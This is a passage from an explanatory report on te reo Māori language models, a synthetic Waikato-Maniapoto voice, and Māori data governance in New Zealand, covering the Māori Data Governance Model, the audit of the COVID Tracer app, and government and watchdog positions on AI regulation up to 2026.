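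### Open models since 2024

Open models have improved greatly since Keegan's tests. In *BYOL*, Microsoft researchers Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) adapted Google's Gemma 3 to te reo Māori and compared it with other open models. They trained it further on about 745 million tokens of Māori web text, English text and English text machine-translated into Māori. They then merged the result with the original Gemma to preserve the model's other abilities.

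| Model | Parameters | Average Māori score | Knowledge test | Reading test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 37 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen 3 | 14 billion | 38 | 45 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 43 | 44 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 46 | 55 | 50 |
| BYOL | 4 billion | 48 | 48 | 51 |
| BYOL | 12 billion | 52 | 52 | 63 |

Guessing would score about 25 on the knowledge and reading tests. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 scored close to that on the reading test, although Qwen 3 scored much higher on the knowledge test. The 12-billion-parameter BYOL model is the same size as NeMo and should fit on Keegan's larger consumer cards. When GPT-5 judged 1,000 pairs of answers to reading questions, it rated the BYOL model about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

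On that test, a model that could run in Hamilton matched a leading commercial model from 2024. Zamir and colleagues did not test the commercial models of late 2026, so the result does not show that it matches those. GPT-5 judged the answers by choosing whichever was closer to a reference answer, which rewards getting the facts right more than writing good Māori.

The table may also overstate BYOL's lead. The researchers used software to translate ten of the benchmarks into Māori, and such tests may be easier for a model trained on machine-translated Māori than for a speaker. On the knowledge test, which professionals translated, the larger Gemma model scores slightly higher than BYOL. BYOL has a clear lead on the reading test, which also uses human translations, but that test's passages come from FLoRes.

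BYOL does not settle the question of governance either. Microsoft has released the models publicly, so anyone, including an iwi, can run one without asking permission. BYOL's Māori text came from the web, and another language model rewrote it for clarity before training. The researchers thank the Government of Nunavut for its help with Inuktitut, an Inuit language, but name no Māori organisation. Keegan's report uses the phrase "ChatGPT reo" for Māori that is well formed but culturally inauthentic, and training on rewritten text could produce more of it.

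### A voice for one dialect

Keegan next worked with Kingsley Eng, then a master's student, to build a synthetic voice that reads text aloud in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. In the University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025), Keegan says young people form a stronger connection with te reo Māori when they hear their own dialect. He also expects people to speak to computers more and type less.

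The voice belongs to Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher who agreed to be recorded. According to an IEEE Spectrum article republished by Telkom University (2026), the team had 7 hours and 45 minutes of usable recordings, whereas developers usually recommend hundreds of hours. They made up for some of the shortage by giving the model pronunciation rules that convert spelling into sounds before training, so it does not have to learn that *keke* (cake) and *kēkē* (armpit) sound different. Of the three open-source systems they tried, Piper worked best, and it can run offline.

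The team evaluated the voice more carefully than Keegan had evaluated the language models. The voice had a word error rate of 6.78%, so listeners or software should be able to make out most of what it says, but the error rate does not measure whether it sounds like Waikato-Maniapoto. A professional evaluator assessed its naturalness, pronunciation and expressiveness, though the IEEE Spectrum article gives no scores.

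The team also asked 68 fluent speakers to tell real recordings from synthetic ones, and the speakers were right 65% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, so the synthetic voice was hard, but not impossible, to tell from Katipa's. Some of the listeners were her relatives, who presumably had an advantage.

Because the imitation succeeded, control matters more, as whoever has the model can make Katipa's voice say anything. Keegan has not released it publicly. He wants guardianship to be held by her three iwi, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, and not by the university. He told 1News, in *What is real?* (2025), that the aim was to protect the voice for her children and later generations. Discussions were still going on in May 2026, so the plan for collective control does not yet show how the three iwi would share it.

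The project also depends on outside help. Google paid for much of the work with an unsolicited gift for "Protocols for responsible Māori language technologies". The University of Waikato describes the gift as unrestricted and substantial but has not disclosed the amount. Keegan says Google attached no conditions and took no ownership, and that the money let him pay Katipa fairly. On those terms Google has no formal control over the voice, although a project that relies on unexpected gifts cannot plan far ahead. Catalyst IT, a Wellington company, donated hosting and computing power for one year.

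The voice only reads text aloud. 1News describes an option that lets a user speak to the tool and hear an answer in Māori, which passes through several systems, including AI. If a foreign chatbot writes the answer, the iwi could control the voice but not the answer's content.

### Supplying data or withholding it

Supporters of cooperation can point out that most people will use te reo Māori through products they already have. If Māori organisations refuse to help, those products may keep getting the language wrong. Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, told Scoop in 2024 that OpenAI and Google would not release tools with such bad pronunciation if proficient speakers were involved. In July 2026, Google and Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori, the Māori Language Commission, announced a collaboration to improve how Google Maps pronounces Māori place names, as Tukaki (2026) reported in *#tereo*.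 Place names are a good subject for cooperation because they are already public and everyone benefits from hearing them said correctly.

Keegan argues that Māori should build their own tools. He says a large company has little reason to look after any one of the world's 8,000 or so languages, and that a language's speakers care about it most. He also thinks the standard Māori of commercial chatbots loses something even when the grammar is right. For example, iwi differ over whether the star cluster Matariki or the star Puanga marks the new year, and he told 1News that a chatbot would give only one answer. A better-trained chatbot could give both answers, so this example is a stronger objection to how current systems answer than to outside ownership.

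ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity can already write fluent standard Māori, and Keegan says companies scraped the data for this "with no input from us". Withholding data cannot undo this, but it has more effect on material that companies do not yet have, such as unpublished recordings of elders and speech in particular dialects. This may also be the material that families most want to protect, and iwi can use it to bargain with companies that want to improve their products.

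The difficulty of keeping control also depends on the kind of tool. For speech it looks manageable, since Te Hiku trained a small recogniser on its own data and Keegan's team made a convincing voice from less than eight hours of recordings. Keegan hopes to build separate language models for Maniapoto, Tūhoe and other iwi later, which would be much harder. At an ordinary reading speed, Katipa's recordings contain perhaps 60,000 words, whereas BYOL used roughly 250 million tokens of Māori web text and still had to start from Google's model. An iwi would probably also have to start from a model it did not govern, so it would control only what it built on top.

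## Consultations, audits and use by government

West, Wilson and colleagues (2020) wrote *Māori Perspectives on Trust and Automated Decision-Making* for the Digital Council, which advised the government on technology. The paper examined whether Māori would accept a government algorithm that makes decisions about them, which Te Taka Keegan's tests of how well a model wrote Māori could not show. The four researchers, including Maui Hudson, reviewed the literature and then held one expert wānanga, a meeting for discussion and deliberation, at Waipapa Marae on 21 October 2020.

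The literature review gave some reasons for automation. ACC, the state accident insurer, uses an algorithm that can settle a simple claim in seconds instead of weeks, and passes difficult claims to a person. The Department of Corrections estimates offenders' risk of reconviction and imprisonment with a tool called RoC*RoI, which holds more than 130,000 criminal histories. The department argued that statistics are more accurate than professional judgement, which may overestimate risk because of stereotypes about ethnic groups.

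The experts at the wānanga doubted that an algorithm could be much fairer than the system around it. One said it was hard to trust automated decisions "when manual decision-making was never trustworthy". Participants also worried that an agency might build a tool to find families who need help, then use it to find people to punish.

Some participants rejected the Digital Council's question. Brainbox, a research group that presented at the meeting, had defined trust as being vulnerable when there is risk but still expecting good results. Participants replied that nobody could reasonably expect Māori to trust government algorithms in that sense. Mitchell Pham, the Digital Council's chair, reported a similar view from a wānanga with Māori data experts: "We will trust the government when they trust us".

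Their proposals were more specific than a general call for consultation. They included:

- a Māori regulatory body to oversee automated systems
- a digital iwi forum with the first right to build systems the government wants
- a professional association of Māori technologists with its own code of ethics
- rules that become stricter as the risk of harm rises, as building regulations do for larger buildings

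One participant compared an algorithm to a carved post, which nobody should leave "alone in the rain". Whoever receives the carving must look after it, and an algorithm likewise needs a named guardian to check that it still works as conditions change.

### What a small expert meeting can show

West and colleagues list 17 participants, at least two of whom were there to present other work. That is enough to find objections that officials had missed and learn the reasoning behind them, but not to show how many Māori share them or whether a benefit claimant in Gisborne would rank them the same way as a data scientist in Auckland.

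Some of the participants also helped write the later frameworks. Caleb Moses went on to co-write the Māori Data Governance Model, and Ben Ritchie and Petera Hudson joined the AI team of Tikanga in Technology.

*Māori Data Governance Model* (Kukutai, Campbell-Kamariera and colleagues, 2023) cites surveys in which Māori typically reported less trust in institutions such as the police than other ethnic groups did. In another survey, Māori were more wary of misuse of the Integrated Data Infrastructure, the government's linked research database.

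Other New Zealanders share some of these worries. Massey University's *Research shows trust needed in digital tech* describes the Digital Council's wider workshops with 186 people, where participants also expressed concern about bias. The demands for Treaty partnership and collective authority are more distinctively Māori, and the evidence for these in particular comes mainly from experts.

### From meetings to prototypes

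Two years later, the university's AI Institute, Tikanga in Technology and the environmental data science project TAIAO hosted a two-day Māori AI wānanga in Hamilton. According to the University of Waikato's *Wānanga works to carve a pathway for Māori Artificial Intelligence* (2022), participants discussed how AI works, how to decolonise algorithms and where AI in New Zealand should go. Keegan argued there that access to government data was only a start, because agencies had chosen what to collect, and he wanted Māori to define and collect their own data. The university's account gives no participant count or formal findings, so it is better evidence of the researchers' agenda than of Māori opinion.

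*Tikanga in technology* (Whaanga, Hudson and Anderson, 2025) describes longer work with particular communities, some of it under related projects. The team built a prototype archive for the Maniapoto iwi and returned more than 1,000 audio files to it. The team also designed access controls based on iwi, hapū and whānau membership that let one person belong to several groups, which ordinary content management systems handle poorly.

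At Te Rau Aroha marae in Bluff, the technologists wanted to make a digital copy of the carved meeting house. The marae's leaders first gave them a smaller job, a story about the navigator Tama Rereti that one of the leaders had already published in a book. If the team handled the story well, it could move on to the house and its genealogies. It did, and the team later reconstructed the house in virtual reality. Some visitors to the virtual house felt uncomfortable because their avatars were wearing shoes indoors.

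This is a practical form of consent because the community could judge the researchers' conduct before risking anything more sensitive. A questionnaire would probably not have revealed the problem with the shoes. Whaanga and colleagues also say that technologists who once needed reminders about data access and control now raise these subjects themselves. That is the team's own assessment, and the report has no accuracy figures for the AI tools they tested.

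Petera Hudson, a different researcher from Maui Hudson, wrote the Massey University doctorate that the programme funded. He worked with his own extended family, from the Whakatōhea iwi, whose members live across New Zealand, Australia and Europe. The family identified 21 elements of Māori knowledge and custom that AI should respect, and he grouped them into five factors to form the Nukutere Model. The model can guide a design for that family, but other families would need to check whether the same elements matter to them.

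### The Māori Data Governance Model

The most developed framework for government is the Māori Data Governance Model, which Te Kāhui Raraunga, the operational arm of the Data Iwi Leaders Group, published in 2023. The Model came from outside the university, although Tahu Kukutai was its lead author. Te Kāhui Raraunga developed it under a 2019 agreement with Stats NZ, the national statistics agency.

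Kukutai and colleagues argue that Māori deal with government agencies more often than other groups, and so appear in more government datasets. But the agencies decide what to ask, and iwi often cannot find or use the resulting data. Māori therefore contribute a disproportionate share of the data without getting its full benefit.

The Model sets out what agencies should do under eight pou, or pillars:

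1. skills and workforce
2. infrastructure
3. collection
4. protection
5. access, sharing and return of data
6. use and reuse
7. quality and system integrity
8. classification

An agency can check its practice against each pillar to find gaps. Kukutai and colleagues also want investment in a data system outside the public sector, so that iwi and hapū would not depend entirely on agencies improving themselves.

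### Auditing the COVID Tracer app

Sterling and colleagues turned the Model into an audit tool with 24 criteria and applied it to NZ COVID Tracer, the Ministry of Health's contact tracing app. The app kept a diary of places a person had visited and used Bluetooth to log nearby phones. The auditors found that it met 7 criteria, partly met 8 and failed 9, as West reports. These are some of their verdicts:

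| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Collect only necessary data | Met | The app collected little, and most of it stayed on the user's phone |
| Share and link data with consent | Met | The ministry received a user's records only if that person had become a case and agreed |
| Use distributed data systems | Partly met | The ministry held uploaded records centrally and kept them for a relatively long time |
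| Avoid racist data practice | Partly met | The app did not discriminate by ethnicity, but it had no te reo Māori version and did too little for people without smartphones |
| Share decisions with Māori | Not met | The auditors found no sign in most of the app's documents that the ministry had engaged Māori groups |
| Store data in New Zealand | Not met | Uploaded data went to Amazon servers in Sydney |
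| Return data to Māori | Not met | Iwi and hapū had no way to repatriate it |

The app did well on the Model's requirements that overlapped with ordinary privacy law and careful engineering, and badly on those that called for Māori authority. An agency could therefore pass a conventional privacy review and still fail most of the requirements specific to Māori data governance.

The government had an opportunity to avoid some of the failures. It had tested a Bluetooth contact tracing card with people from Te Arawa, a group of iwi around Rotorua, but did not extend that partnership to the app.

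The audit has limits. The auditors reached their verdicts in an online workshop, using official documents, interviews and their own knowledge of the app. They refused to calculate a score because it would suggest more precision than their judgements could support, so "7 out of 24" is not a mark of 29%. The ministry released the app in May 2020, three years before the Model existed, so the audit can show how far the app was from the new standard but not that officials ignored it.

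The governance audit does not show that a higher rating would have slowed the virus. About 60% of the public used the contact-tracing app, a high rate for a voluntary app, but it had little effect, mainly because human contact tracers did not make full use of it. Māori were more than twice as likely to die from COVID-19 as Europeans and other groups, so it matters whether shared control would have improved contact tracing, but a governance audit cannot show this.

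COVID Tracer was not an AI system in the usual sense. An audit of a machine learning tool would have to examine training data and error rates, which are harder to judge from an agency's documents.

### Privacy for a group

The auditors split the Model's privacy criterion into personal and collective privacy. The app met the first but only partly met the second, which is harder to turn into a rule.

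West and colleagues give the example of the police programme that tests wastewater for methamphetamine and other drugs. The programme complies with privacy law because the results identify no individual. But the results do describe communities, and they could lead police or newspapers to treat everyone in a small town differently.

Tikanga in Technology developed a Māori Data Privacy Framework for such cases, with guidance from a group of elders. It uses four concepts: mana (authority), tapu (restriction), mauri (life force) and hau (vital essence). In the wastewater example, a test based on mana might be whether publication would damage the community's standing, even if nobody could identify a resident.

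Researchers tried the framework with one hapū, Ngāti Tiipa. West reports that it helped the hapū work through privacy concerns and develop its own approach to governance, but that hapū would need more resources to apply it. The trial also suggested that the framework should make whanaungatanga (kinship and relationships) more explicit. These results are encouraging for a first trial, but they do not show how the framework would work in a dispute between two hapū or with an agency that disagreed with the outcome.

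### Adoption in words and changes in practice

Government agencies have accepted much of this language. Stats NZ worked with Māori researchers on Ngā Tikanga Paihere, a framework that draws on ten tikanga concepts to guide researchers using the Integrated Data Infrastructure. West credits the framework with encouraging users to think about the consequences for Māori, but points out that by itself it gives Māori neither control over access to the data nor more access of their own.

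The Algorithm Charter of 2020 is a set of commitments on transparency, bias, human oversight and Māori perspectives that government agencies can choose to sign. In its submission on the draft, Te Mana Raraunga asked for regular public reporting on how algorithms affect Māori. Participants at the 2020 wānanga described the charter as an "opt-in, self-assessment model". Critics can quote the public commitments an agency makes by signing, but the agency itself judges whether it has met them.

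More recent examples follow the same pattern. Guidance on dns.govt.nz says agencies "should" update their processes for Māori data before they make information-sharing agreements, and refers them to the Model. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (MFAT) has its own *Māori Data Governance Strategy* (2024), with a governance group and a roadmap. Outside government, Kremer (2025) adapted the eight pillars into a checklist for health research, under which researchers who cannot include Māori participation should explain why. All three documents could change what people do, but they are evidence only of intentions.

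Te Whata, a data platform that Te Kāhui Raraunga designed and runs, is better evidence of a change in practice. It contains census, education and health data about iwi, who can add their own data and keep it closed to everyone else. During the pandemic, iwi used the platform's vaccination figures to decide which neighbourhoods to visit.

In 2021 the Ministry of Health refused to give the Whānau Ora Commissioning Agency, which funds Māori health and social services, the details of unvaccinated Māori across the North Island. The agency sued, and the ministry changed its decision after the High Court twice ordered it to reconsider. The case shows that Treaty principles can affect the outcome when a court reviews an official decision. It also shows a drawback of collective control, since the people on the list had not individually agreed that the agency could have their details.

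Data storage has also changed, though not always as advocates want. In 2024 Te Tumu Paeroa, which administers Māori land, agreed to use Microsoft's New Zealand data centres. This keeps the data in the country but leaves it with an American company. Te Kāhui Raraunga's alternative, Te Pā Tūwatawata, is a network that would store data at marae under Māori ownership.

In November 2025, West concluded that uptake of the Māori frameworks remained voluntary and depended largely on the organisations that already control the data. She said a more basic obstacle was that agencies often did not label Māori data, so the people with rights in it could not find it. A duty to consult Māori about their data has little effect if an agency does not know which data that is.

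### The iwi proposal and the government's case

Te Kāhui Raraunga proposed stronger rules for AI in October 2025. According to RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025), its framework calls for an overhaul of the Algorithm Charter, an independent monitoring body and a public register of the algorithms that agencies use. Agencies would monitor their systems for bias and be able to change or stop using them if it emerged.

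The register is probably the easiest of these to introduce, and the others partly depend on it. Participants in 2020 said that nobody can tell which systems are dangerous without looking at them. A register would let an iwi find out that an agency uses a risk score and ask how it works, but not stop the agency from using the score. An entry that gave only a name and a purpose would help very little.

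The government prefers lighter regulation of AI. Its AI strategy of July 2025 argues that New Zealand has been slow to adopt AI and is losing productivity as a result. It also argues that existing laws on privacy, human rights and consumer protection already apply, and that new rules could discourage investment. The government's 2025 guidance on generative AI for public servants relies on agencies to manage the risks themselves.

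The Māori experts in 2020 also thought legislation was too slow to be the main safeguard, and wanted guidelines that could change with the technology. But they wanted a Māori regulator as well, and the government's approach includes no equivalent.

Existing law also leaves gaps, including the Privacy Act's lack of protection for groups. Knobel (2026) notes in *Does the Responsible AI Guidance Adequately Protect Māori in Predictive Workplace Safety* that AI is becoming part of high-risk regulatory work such as workplace safety, where a bad prediction could send inspectors to the wrong place. An agency can reasonably experiment with a tool that summarises meetings, but the argument for discretion is weaker when the tool affects someone's safety, income or liberty.

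Parliament has sometimes gone beyond guidance and legislated. In 2021 it barred the use of COVID Tracer data for anything except public health, so no minister could quietly withdraw that protection. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori technology ethicist, lists five statutes passed between 2020 and 2025 under the heading of Te Tiriti and data, covering education, statistics, health, digital identity and customer data. Māori can cite these laws in argument, but the government's review of Treaty clauses could weaken them. The Human Rights Commission warned that changes meant to simplify the law could instead make it confusing (Tukaki, 2026, *Human Rights Commission Warns Treaty Clause Changes Could Create Legal Confusion*).

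### The watchdogs' positions in 2026

Two independent watchdogs moved closer to the Māori position in 2026. One of them, the Privacy Commissioner, said in July that protecting privacy must go together with recognising Māori perspectives on data (Tukaki, 2026, *Privacy Commissioner Urges Māori Voice in the Future of Data*).

In August, the Human Rights Commission's *AI and Digital Technologies* called for a national strategy that treats Māori data sovereignty as "foundational", and for a national approach to assessing AI risks that would include private companies. It also supported a public-sector register of algorithms, a system for reporting harm and an AI safety institute.

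The Human Rights Commission agrees with the government that New Zealand does not need an entirely new framework, because human rights law and Te Tiriti already provide one. They disagree about how many institutions and processes are needed to apply it. Stephen Rainbow, the Chief Human Rights Commissioner, said people have a right to know when technology makes decisions about them and how to challenge the result (LiveNews.co.nz's *Human Rights Commission calls for human rights-centred approach to AI and digital* (2026)). The Commission also asked for money to lead the work on risk assessment, so it has an institutional interest in the outcome.

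Neither watchdog can require the government to adopt these policies. The Commission made its recommendations three months before the general election set for 7 November 2026, which left the next government to decide whether to act on them.
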